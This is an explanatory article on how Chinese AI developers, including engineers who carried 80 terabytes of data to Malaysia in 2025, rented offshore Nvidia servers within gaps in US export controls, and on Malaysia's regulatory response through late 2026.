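# Chinese AI engineers who flew hard drives to Malaysia to train on Nvidia servers

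## Why could a Chinese company rent chips that it was not allowed to buy?

In early March 2025, four engineers from a Chinese AI company flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. They used the data on the drives to train an AI model on about 300 rented servers with advanced Nvidia chips, which their employer could not have bought without a US licence. Huang and Lin (2025) reported the trip that June in the Wall Street Journal article *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, without naming the company.

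Export controls require a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology to certain countries or users. Since 2022 the United States has applied them to the chips that do most AI work, to slow China's military use of AI. The controls apply when a chip moves or changes hands. Renting time on somebody else's chips involves neither, so in the spring of 2025 a Chinese company could still rent chips that it was not allowed to buy.

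### What training needs and what it yields

An AI model of this kind consists largely of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine its output for any input. To set the weights during training, the developer runs examples through the model, measures the error in the output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this a great many times.

Training a large model on a single chip would take years, and the model's weights may not fit in the chip's memory. Developers therefore divide the work among hundreds or thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results over fast links. The chips are usually close together, and a run can last weeks or months. Computing on this scale is the part of the process that is hard to obtain and that US controls target.

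The data and results are much easier to move than the chips. A model's weights are a computer file, and anyone with the file can copy it and run the model on other machines. Huang and Lin report that the engineers in Malaysia went home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including model parameters. A developer needs the cluster only during the training run, so renting can work as well as buying.

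### How the chip controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Licence requirements under the EAR apply when someone exports an item from the United States, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. An in-country transfer means a change of end use or end user, so a server can need a new licence even if it isn't moved.

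Taiwanese factories make most of Nvidia's advanced chips, and many of those chips never pass through the United States. US export controls still cover them through the foreign direct product rule. For specified destinations and users, this rule applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of listed US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that is itself such a product.

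On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued a general rule that required licences for sending these chips to China. A year later, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) widened the controls. It extended the licence requirement to more countries on the Export Administration Regulations' lists of destinations of concern, to make transshipment harder, but Malaysia was not one of them. It also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), which includes China.

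Under the ownership test, a Chinese company could no longer register a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur or Singapore and have it buy Nvidia servers as a local firm would. The subsidiary needed a licence, just as its parent did.

BIS also knew that renting remained possible. In the same document, it cited "credible open source reporting" that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers outside China. The remedies it adopted covered where chips went and who acquired them. It asked cloud providers and others to comment on possible further rules for cloud services, including a requirement that providers know their customers. Thea Kendler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Biden, told Huang and Lin that Chinese remote access was "something we were consistently concerned about". No rule against renting came into force in the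 almost year and a half between the 2023 rule and the engineers' flight.

### Why renting fell outside

The legal position goes back to January 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered a company's questions about "grid" and "cloud" computing, then fairly new ways of selling computer time over the internet. BIS (2009) replied that providing computing capacity is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the customer. If the provider also sent the customer controlled software or non-public technical instructions, sending those would be an export.

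According to two other answers in the letter, the provider does not count as the exporter when a customer sends its results abroad, and it does not have to ask about the customer's nationality, because the service itself falls outside the EAR.

The letter was the most permissive statement of the policy, but it did contain an exception. Separate provisions restrict what a "U.S. person" may do anywhere in the world, including providing services that involve no export. BIS wrote that such a person would need a licence to provide computing capacity while knowing that it would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons activities.

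In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considered whether foreigners who used software on an American server had received an export of that software. It concluded that they had not, because the user sends data in and gets processed data back while the software stays on the server. DeButts (2014) counted this as the third BIS opinion to follow the same reasoning. However, an advisory opinion answers one inquirer on the facts supplied, and BIS warned that different facts could bring different obligations.

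Nobody in 2009 was renting out clusters to train large AI models. Applied to one, though, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. A supplier ships Nvidia servers to a data center in Malaysia whose owner has no Chinese parent. Neither the country nor the buyer triggers the licence requirement.
2. The data center installs the servers and keeps them.
3. A Chinese company rents the servers. The data center supplies a service and ships its customer no chips.
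4. The customer takes the trained weights home. These are the customer's own results, and BIS was not enforcing any control on model weights.

The law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) also concludes that, until November 2026, US export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to users in places where exporting the chips themselves would require a licence. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, calls such rentals "perfectly legal" even when the data center is in the United States.

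Tan, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, also points out that BIS could have attached conditions to chip export licences to limit whom a foreign data center could serve, but had not done so. Shipments to Malaysia did not need a licence, so BIS would first have had to require one.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the final days of the Biden administration, on 15 January 2025, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule would have set up a tiered, worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and new controls on certain model weights. It would have capped the number of chips that countries such as Malaysia could buy.

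The rule set conditions on buyers as well as caps. Countries and companies that accepted safety and security measures would get access to large clusters of advanced chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The rule also split an existing approval for trusted data centers into a "universal" and a "national" version, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025).

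It is less certain that the rule would have kept Chinese tenants out. Kendler told Huang and Lin that overseas buyers would have had to agree to national-security conditions on how they used the chips, and that these could have included a bar on access by Chinese companies. Whether they did would have depended on the terms BIS later set. Exporters also did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, about ten weeks after the engineers flew out.

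On 13 May, two days before that date, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, and Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told the agency not to enforce it, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The Trump administration said it was doing so because the caps would unnecessarily burden Nvidia and other US companies. The rule formally remained in place for another eighteen months, until the November 2026 rule on remote access removed most of it. Until then, according to Morrison Foerster, companies could not be sure whether the parts that only codified older BIS guidance still applied.

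### The guidance of 13 May 2025

BIS put out new guidance on the day it dropped the rule. Huang and Lin summarised it as a warning that US companies must take steps to prevent customers from using US chips to train Chinese AI models. The document itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025), is narrower. It lists these activities:

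- exporting, re-exporting or transferring advanced chips to a party such as a cloud provider, with "knowledge" that the provider will use them to train AI models for or on behalf of parties headquartered in China, another D:5 country or Macau;
- transferring chips that a provider already has, with "knowledge" that the recipient will use them for such training;
- any support, contract work, service or employment by a U.S. person, with "knowledge" that it will or may assist such training.

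The listed activities "may trigger a license requirement" only if whoever carries them out has "knowledge" that the finished model will serve a military-intelligence purpose or user, or one connected with weapons of mass destruction. The requirement therefore depended on knowledge of both whom the training was for and what the model was for. If a supplier knew only that its servers would train a shopping assistant for a firm in Shanghai, this guidance did not require a licence for that sale.

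"Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS reminded exporters that they may not "self-blind" to avoid finding out. Separate guidance issued with the statement covered diversion, the movement of controlled goods to a user or country for which they were not licensed. Wiley's alert *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* highlights a recommendation in that guidance to give extra review to data centers of 10 megawatts or more, because they may be able to offer large numbers of chips for training on behalf of countries of concern.

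Lawyers summarised the policy statement differently. Crowell & Moring included the condition about weapons and military intelligence. Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related to Artificial Intelligence* omitted it and described possible enforcement against providers who know, or have reason to know, that a model is for a party from a country of concern.

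The narrower reading is the better one, although the policy statement's wording can suggest the broader one. Near its end, the statement refers to activities that may trigger a licence requirement, "including training of AI models" for parties headquartered in D:5 countries, without repeating the condition. But the condition introduces the list and governs it, and the statement relies on existing controls in part 744 of the EAR without claiming to create a new one. It could not easily have created one, because the May documents "are not regulations", according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. They did raise what BIS expected of companies checking their customers.

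BIS also warned in the guidance that it might add foreign parties to the US Entity List for training models on behalf of Chinese companies if those models "could support" weapons or military-intelligence uses. That is a much lower bar than knowledge of an actual use, and BIS could list a party even if nobody had broken the EAR. Suppliers need a licence to provide controlled goods to anyone on the list, so the threat is a serious commercial risk for a Malaysian data center that depends on Nvidia hardware.

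### The law in spring 2025

US law at that point forbade anyone without a licence to ship the 300 servers to China, or to sell them to the Chinese developer or any subsidiary it controlled, in Malaysia or elsewhere. It also barred US persons from knowingly helping with training for a weapons programme. These prohibitions applied in both March and May, because the guidance interpreted existing controls.

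A Malaysian-owned data center could lawfully buy the servers, and on BIS's published reasoning it could rent them to a Chinese company for ordinary commercial work. Huang and Lin describe the training data as spreadsheets, images and video clips, and nothing in their account suggests any other purpose.

The rules were much less clear about how carefully a supplier or landlord had to check its customers. Under the 2009 opinion, providers did not have to ask a customer's nationality, but under the 2025 guidance, companies were supposed to watch for signs of Chinese training and not ignore them. Huang and Lin report that several intermediaries usually stand between Nvidia and the Chinese user. This makes it hard to tell whether anyone has broken a rule, since each firm may know only the next one in the chain.

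Some rentals also arguably needed a licence, whatever the model was for. An in-country transfer includes a change of end user, and a note in the October 2023 rule names the "end-user" among the parties whose Chinese headquarters can bring a foreign-made chip under the EAR. If a tenant with exclusive use of 300 servers for months is their end user, the lease starts to look like a transfer to a Chinese company. The 2009 opinion and the later conduct of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) support the opposite view. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS presented its control on data centers that serve Chinese companies as new, and as "a logical extension of existing controls", which would be an odd description of something the law already required. Yet according to Morrison Foerster, the same document makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the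 legal status of earlier data center deployments that Chinese companies used remotely. Most of the evidence suggests that an ordinary commercial rental was lawful in spring 2025, but BIS has not conceded this.

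## What did the engineers do, and how unusual was it?

The company had carried data to Malaysia at least once before the March 2025 flight. According to Huang and Lin, its engineers had used the same data center in July 2024 and packed the drives into one piece of luggage. The company worked through a subsidiary in Singapore that time.

Late in 2024, the data center asked for a change because Nvidia and its vendors had begun to audit more strictly who was using the chips. Both the data center and the Chinese developer thought a Malaysian company might attract less scrutiny, so the developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. This probably didn't affect whether the rental was lawful, but it made the Chinese tenant harder for a supplier to spot.

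Engineers spent more than eight weeks in China refining the data sets and adjusting the training program, because they knew major changes would be hard once the data had left the country. The four who made the trip took 15 drives each, 60 in all, this time split among four suitcases to avoid suspicion at Malaysian customs. They were back in China by the time the Wall Street Journal published its report on 12 June.

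### What the account rests on

Huang and Lin attribute their description of the planning to unnamed people involved in it. They cite a corporate registry document for the directors and parent of the Kuala Lumpur company. The document is good evidence that the company existed and of who formally ran and owned it, but not of what it rented or why. The reporters give no separate source for most of the other details, including the number of servers and the contents of the drives.

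They also do not name the Chinese developer, the data center or the company in Kuala Lumpur. They do not give the type of Nvidia chip, the kind of model, the rent or the length of the training run, and it is not clear how good the finished model was. The US Commerce Department and Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) did not respond to their requests for comment.

The technology sites that covered the story in the following days repeated the Journal's report, so they do not independently confirm it. Readers can still check the figures against one another and against what the hardware of the time could do.

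### How much data was on the drives?

Huang and Lin write that the drives contained 80 terabytes. That averages about 1.3 terabytes for each of the 60 drives, roughly what a cheap portable drive holds. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* took 80 terabytes to be the amount on each drive and gave a total of 4.8 petabytes (4,800 terabytes). TechRadar also wrote of petabytes, while Wccftech gave a combined capacity of just over 80 terabytes.

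The petabyte figure is almost certainly a misreading. The largest hard disks sold in 2025 held about 36 terabytes, so 60 of them could have carried a little over 2 petabytes at most. A few data-center solid-state drives held more than 80 terabytes, but these were expensive specialist parts, and Huang and Lin refer to hard drives.

The figure could also mean 80 terabytes per suitcase, or 320 terabytes in total and 5.3 per drive, which ordinary hardware could easily manage. The number of drives slightly favours this reading, since four 20-terabyte disks could have held 80 terabytes. But the company may have packed spare copies, and a data center can load the data faster by reading many small drives at the same time. At a typical 150 megabytes a second, a drive with 1.3 terabytes on it takes about two and a half hours to read, while a full 20-terabyte disk takes most of a day even at 250 megabytes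 a second. The Journal's wording most naturally means 80 terabytes in total, so the rest of this section uses that figure.

### Would sending it online have taken months?

Huang and Lin report that the engineers decided to fly because transferring that much data over the internet could take months. The actual time depends on the speed of the connection, which the reporters do not give. The estimates below assume the connection runs at full speed day and night.

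| Reading of the report | Total data | Time at 100 megabits a second | Time at 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 terabytes in all | 80 terabytes | 74 days | 7 days |
| 80 terabytes per suitcase | 320 terabytes | 296 days | 30 days |
| 80 terabytes per drive | 4.8 petabytes | 12 years | 444 days |

Sending 80 terabytes takes two months or more only if the sustained speed is about 120 megabits a second or less. That is plausible for an ordinary business connection out of China, which the engineers may have had, since traffic across the Chinese border often moves much more slowly than traffic inside the country. A company that leased a dedicated international line at 1 gigabit a second would have finished in about a week.

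Even a week-long upload would have taken longer than a flight. The engineers could not send the final data until they had finished preparing it, so the upload time would have come on top of much of the eight weeks they had already spent.

Tom's Hardware adds another motive, that a long transfer might attract attention, which Huang and Lin do not report. In their account, the engineers chose drives for speed, and the worry about being noticed concerned customs and the suppliers' audits.

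The results would have been easier to send over the internet than the training data. They came to several hundred gigabytes, and 500 gigabytes would take about eleven hours at 100 megabits a second, so the engineers could probably have sent the model home overnight.

### How large was the cluster?

Servers for AI training usually hold eight GPUs, the processors that do most of the computing. Semafor, for example, described servers on sale in China that each held eight high-end chips and were worth around $300,000. Lee and Chen's *Inventec wins Datasection server deal to supply first B300 AI supercluster* gives the same ratio, with 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 servers. On that basis, 300 servers would have held about 2,400 GPUs and, at Semafor's price, would have cost about $90 million to buy. Both numbers are estimates, and the price could be very different for another chip.

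A cluster of that size could train a serious model by the standards of the time. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. V3 had drawn wide attention for its strong performance at a low reported cost. Its full training took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, which 2,400 chips of the same kind could supply in about 48 days. The engineers had at most fourteen weeks between their flight and the Journal's report, which was enough time for a run of that size.

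The data they brought home could also have contained a large model. Developers commonly store each weight in one or two bytes, so a 500-gigabyte file could hold 250 billion to 500 billion weights. But the data may have included logs or several saved versions of a much smaller model. None of this shows that the company trained anything comparable to V3, since it may have used the servers less efficiently than DeepSeek did, or for only part of the time.

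The comparison with V3 is also dated. By May 2026, Tan judged that about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips were enough to fine-tune (adapt) an existing frontier model, but far too few to train a new one.

### Other Chinese tenants

Renting servers abroad was already common. Huang and Lin describe a second case in Malaysia, in which a Beijing technology firm took over a lease on 200 AI servers that a data center had set aside for an American cloud company. They also spoke to Adam Ooi, a director of a Malaysian family office, who put $5 million into a fund that buys AI servers and leases them out. The fund's manager lined up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia before buying hundreds of Nvidia servers. Ooi said he had been told to "move fast before the rules tighten up".

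The largest Chinese technology companies were also training models abroad. According to The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times report, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in data centers across Southeast Asia. Two people with direct knowledge said that offshore training had risen steadily since April 2025, when the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China. The companies typically leased space in data centers that non-Chinese firms owned and ran. DeepSeek was an exception and trained in China, where it had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the export bans.

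Reporters have traced one such deal from the chipmaker to the tenant. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarises a Journal investigation of INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that works on AI for finance and health:

1. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a company in California that builds servers.
2. Aivres found INF Tech as a customer for the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison.
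3. With INF Tech's contract signed, Indosat bought 32 server racks from Aivres for about $100 million. Each rack held 72 Blackwell chips, 2,304 in all.
4. Indosat had the racks running at its site in Jakarta by October 2025, and INF Tech used them remotely.

Lawyers told the Journal that the deal was legal. INF Tech said it did no military research and complied with US export controls, and Indosat's chief executive said Chinese and American customers went through the same checks. The deal involved almost the same number of chips as the estimate for the Malaysian cluster, but INF Tech signed under its own name.

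Later deals were much larger. In March 2026 the Journal reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia that the Southeast Asian firm Aolani Cloud would operate, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. That is probably about fifteen times as many as the engineers had. Nvidia had no objection and called the arrangement legal, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*.

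Tencent, another Chinese technology giant, rented access to Blackwell chips from the Japanese company Datasection. Tan describes this as a $1.2 billion deal for 15,000 chips. The Financial Times, as quoted by Wccftech, says only that the contracts covered "a significant portion" of the 15,000, and adds that Tencent dealt with Datasection through a third party.

Tan writes that at least eleven state-linked entities have also sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries. The number matches a Reuters review of public tenders from August 2024, so the evidence is older than it may appear. According to Verdict's *Chinese entities use cloud services to access restricted US AI chips* (2024), the review found that the eleven had sought restricted US technologies or cloud services from companies such as Amazon. A tender is a request for offers, so the count shows demand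 among state-linked bodies, but not that all eleven got access or that they got it in a third country.

By November 2026 Chinese companies were hurrying to reserve capacity before Washington could act. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters report, a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed reserving Nvidia chips overseas, and other companies had contacted data-center operators. The report relies on three unnamed people, who said the companies feared that a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would help a bill restricting remote access pass Congress. Nvidia was also limiting these rentals. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that the company's cloud partners faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers.

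Flying the data over in suitcases seems to have been unusual. Neither the Financial Times report on Alibaba and ByteDance nor the account of INF Tech's deal mentions anyone flying data to a data center. Companies with faster connections or less data to move would not have needed to.

### Renting and smuggling

The engineers carried their own data out of China and brought results back, while the Nvidia chips stayed in Malaysia. Press accounts often treat the operation as smuggling, but smuggling chips means moving them into China without the US licence they need.

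Smugglers move the chips themselves. Semafor reports that more than 70 distributors in China openly advertised what they said were Nvidia products, and that one student earned $600 for carrying six chips through customs in Singapore. In a much larger case, US prosecutors in March 2026 charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other people with conspiring to divert servers to China. A company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro, and prosecutors said a substantial portion went on to China. AsiaOne reports that the defendants have not been convicted.

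The confusion also appears in reference sources. OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, describes the trip as smuggling and as a breach of export-control obligations. Nothing in the Journal's report supports the second claim. PC Gamer made a similar mistake about INF Tech when it wrote that the 2,300 chips had reached China, when they were in Jakarta.

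Buying smuggled chips and renting servers abroad both have practical drawbacks for a Chinese developer. Smuggled chips resell for perhaps one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), and Nvidia will not service them. But the buyer keeps the chips and can use them in China. The Financial Times reported that Chinese technology giants are not allowed to move private data out of the country, so they have to train at home when they customise a model on a local client's data. A developer that rents abroad gets working machines with support, but can lose them when the lease ends or the rules change.

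Demand can also shift between smuggling and offshore training. Huang and Lin found that companies were turning to offshore training partly because smuggling had become harder. In November 2026, as rentals came under threat, traders in China were stockpiling restricted chips, although Reuters' sources attributed this to fears of a crackdown on smuggling itself.

Nobody knows precisely how much computing power each route supplies. Researchers measure it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total peak speed. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

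ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China rents about 1 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It counts known and suspected clusters, adds a multiplier for undiscovered ones, and calls the result "the mother of all uncertainties". King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million and thinks the true number is probably near the bottom. Her upper figure covers roughly all the compute in the world that might be available to rent, so it is a poor guide to how much China actually uses. These estimates suggest that renting was at least as important as smuggling, though the ranges overlap too much to be sure. If the 300 servers in Malaysia held H100s, they made up less than 0.5% of the rented total.

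ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use much of this rented capacity for large training runs, because of the signal delay between China and a distant data center. A reader disputed this in the comments and suggested that Chinese limits on exporting user data were the bigger obstacle. The reader has the better case, because the fast links that training depends on run between chips inside the data center. Once the engineers had loaded the drives, the distance to Beijing hardly mattered.

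## How has Malaysia responded?

On 18 June 2025, six days after the Journal's report, Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, said it was checking with other agencies whether anyone had broken a domestic law. According to Bernama's *MITI Probes Alleged Breach Involving Nvidia-powered AI Chips*, the ministry said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under the Strategic Trade Act, Malaysia's 2010 law on the export, transit and transshipment of sensitive goods. It also said that data centers were free to make their own commercial decisions within Malaysian law.

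The Act left little to prosecute because it mainly concerns goods that leave Malaysia or pass through it, and the servers stayed in place. A data center had rented computing time to a company registered in Kuala Lumpur, which is ordinary business. The engineers could still have committed an offence unrelated to the chips, such as making a false customs declaration about the hard drives, but Huang and Lin report nothing of that kind.

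MITI also offered to help other governments monitor trade in sensitive goods under their own export controls. It described Malaysia as neutral on unilateral sanctions, but advised companies to follow any foreign controls that applied to their international business, to avoid being sanctioned themselves. An AFP report, Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), paraphrased the ministry as saying it was illegal to circumvent export controls. In the statement as Bernama quotes it, MITI says Malaysia "stands firm" against companies that try to do so, but cites no law against circumventing another country's controls.

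MITI does not appear to have published a result of this inquiry. The closest statement came on 15 July 2025, when the trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, told reporters that his ministry had so far found no evidence of AI chip smuggling and was still investigating with the police and customs (The Vibes, *MITI finds no evidence of AI chip smuggling, says Tengku Zafrul*, 2025). He was talking about chips that might have left Malaysia, while the June inquiry concerned chips that a Chinese company had used there. Singapore had charged three men with fraud that spring in a case involving servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Its government said that the servers had gone to Malaysia and that their final destination was unknown.

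### The permit of July 2025

The day before that press conference, MITI announced in *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) that anyone exporting such chips from Malaysia, or moving them through it, now needed a permit under the Strategic Trade Act. The ministry used section 12 of the Act, a "catch-all" provision for goods that are not on Malaysia's list of strategic items, and called this a way to close regulatory gaps while it considered adding the chips to the list. It had still not added them by July 2026, when a trade notification, WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026), recorded the measure as a control on "unlisted" goods.

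The legal text, MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), defines the chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), using the same thresholds as the US rule of October 2023. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 4,800, enough to fall under the directive. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. The directive also covers computers that contain such chips, so the servers that MITI had called uncontrolled in June became controlled goods in July, at least for anyone moving them out of Malaysia.

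An exporter must notify MITI at least 30 days ahead, and applies for the permit once the authorities have decided to let the shipment proceed. The application must include the re-export licence from the country of origin, so a Malaysian permit for Nvidia chips depends partly on a US decision. Under MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*, a company that deliberately fails to comply faces a fine of up to RM20 million (about $5 million), and an individual faces up to ten years in prison.

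The directive imposes a narrower duty than the ministry's announcement described. It requires notification if the exporter knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that the chips are for a "restricted activity", which means one that supports weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems. The instructions in MITI's guideline omit this condition and call for an assessment form whenever a chip meets the technical thresholds. The directive is also broader than the announcement in that it applies regardless of the chips' country of origin, as the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners notes in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips*. A careful exporter would file the form anyway, but a prosecutor who had to prove a weapons connection could find it hard to bring an ordinary commercial shipment within section 12.

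These controls don't cover renting servers. The *Malaysia Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010) defines "export" first as taking items out of the country by land, sea or air. A tenant who trains a model in Johor, the southern state with most of the new data centers, takes no chips out of the country. The tenant does take the trained model home, and the Act's term "items" includes technology as well as goods, so Malaysia could conceivably try to control model weights, but the directive lists only hardware. The directive also doesn't restrict imports, so a data center can bring in as many servers as US law allows it to buy.

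The permit may even have made renting servers more attractive, because it added a risk for smugglers who sent chips through Malaysia but not for Chinese tenants. Stephen Innes of SPI Asset Management told Bernama that the permit requirement did not directly hinder Malaysia's data center expansion, but that companies would have to be more careful about sourcing and paperwork.

### The trade agreement of October 2025

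Malaysia promised much more three months later in the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), which President Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed on 26 October 2025. Under Article 5.2, Malaysia is to bring itself into line with every unilateral US export control that is "in force" and stop its companies from undermining these controls. It is also to cooperate, within its own law, in restricting its nationals' dealings with parties on the US Entity List. The United States may take this cooperation into account when it administers its export controls.

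"In force" could mean only the US controls that existed in October 2025, or it could include later ones. The narrower reading would not affect Chinese tenants, because the United States had no general control on renting at that date. The broader reading is more natural, because the article gives no cut-off date and the duty to align with US controls is a continuing one. On that reading, Malaysia agreed in advance to align with the November 2026 rule on remote access.

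The promise binds the Malaysian government, not the data centers. Malaysia has to carry it out "through its domestic regulatory process", so a data center with a Chinese tenant breaks no Malaysian law until Malaysia passes one. The agreement takes effect 60 days after the two governments confirm to each other that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they agree on another date, and either side can withdraw with 180 days' notice. In November 2026, MITI was still saying that Malaysia did not enforce other countries' unilateral controls, which is hard to reconcile with Article 5.2.

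### Megaspeed

MITI said this in connection with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that buys from Nvidia. US authorities were investigating whether Megaspeed had helped get around the chip controls, which the company denied. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, rented space in data centers and installed its own servers there.

Speedmatrix was suspected either of sending chips on to China or of keeping them in Malaysia for Chinese customers to use. Only the first could violate Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act, and only if the company sent the chips without a permit after July 2025. The New York Times had reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, which Malaysian law allows.

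Johari Abdul Ghani, the trade minister by then, made the same distinction on 12 November. He said he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. If the company was buying chips for its own use in data centers, he said, "I cannot see what law that we need to use" (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026).

His ministry, MITI, sounded firmer the next day. It was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix or its parent had re-exported any chips, and it denied that it had ever cleared either company, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). Officials had visited the data centers where Speedmatrix was a tenant, but only as part of routine monitoring. MITI's position is compatible with Johari's statement, because he was speaking of chips that stayed in Malaysia and MITI was looking for re-exports.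 MITI also confirmed that importing AI chips required no permit, so Malaysia had no licensing record of what Speedmatrix had brought in.

The United States acted first, putting Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List on 24 November, Malaysian time, over a "significant risk" that they were involved in diversion. It listed Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia. In *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms*, Tan Ai Leng (2026) reported for Singapore's Business Times that MITI had replied that only Speedmatrix and MSFusion were Malaysian entities. PT Megaspeed is an Indonesian subsidiary, and Malaysia's investment authority, MIDA, had no record of it as a data center operator or tenant.

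MIDA's task was to advise every data center operator not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. This advice goes further than the listing, which restricts the supply of controlled goods, but MITI announced no penalty for ignoring it.

Operators had commercial reasons to follow it anyway. DayOne, a Singapore data center company that hopes to list its shares in the United States, began telling its lenders on 24 November that it was cutting ties with Speedmatrix, which leased 18 megawatts from it. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) takes this from a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. A data center company that needs American investors and Nvidia hardware can hardly keep such a customer, even if Malaysian law allows it. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at full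 load, so 18 megawatts could run up to about 1,800 of them, six times as many as the engineers rented in 2025.

On 30 November, Johari urged Nvidia to be more open about who buys its chips because Malaysia could not enforce its rules without this information, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt urges Nvidia to be transparent about Megaspeed* (2026).

### The November 2026 rule

The US rule on remote access was a wider problem because it affected operators that had never dealt with Megaspeed. Johari first said, on 18 November, that they should comply. He told Reuters that the rule would give investors "clear direction", according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The same day, he told Malaysian reporters that he was asking Washington to explain the rule. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged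 re-exports* (2026) reports that his questions were about licensing and about data centers that serve third parties.

The point about third parties matters most for renting, because an operator may know its own customer but not the customer's customers. The Chinese developer in 2025 had used a local company to hide its involvement. Johari said Malaysia would inform all 117 approved data center projects once Washington had officially set out the requirements. He also said Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants re-exporting chips, and would need names and shipping documents before it could act.

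Malaysia was also considering a law that would require anyone applying to build a data center to disclose its operator, its location and the number of GPUs they planned to bring in. Johari said the aim was to ensure that chips under US restrictions were imported for domestic use, not re-export. The disclosures would help officials notice if servers disappeared. As he described them, though, they would not include tenants, so in 2025 they would have shown officials the 300 servers but not who was using them.

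Anwar's answer in Parliament on 1 December is harder to interpret. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) presents it as accepting the US rule for American companies but refusing to extend it to others. But Anwar described a different condition, under which chips that American companies produce in Malaysia "cannot be exported to other countries except the US". He would not agree to anything more, including a ban on companies from China or elsewhere investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets.

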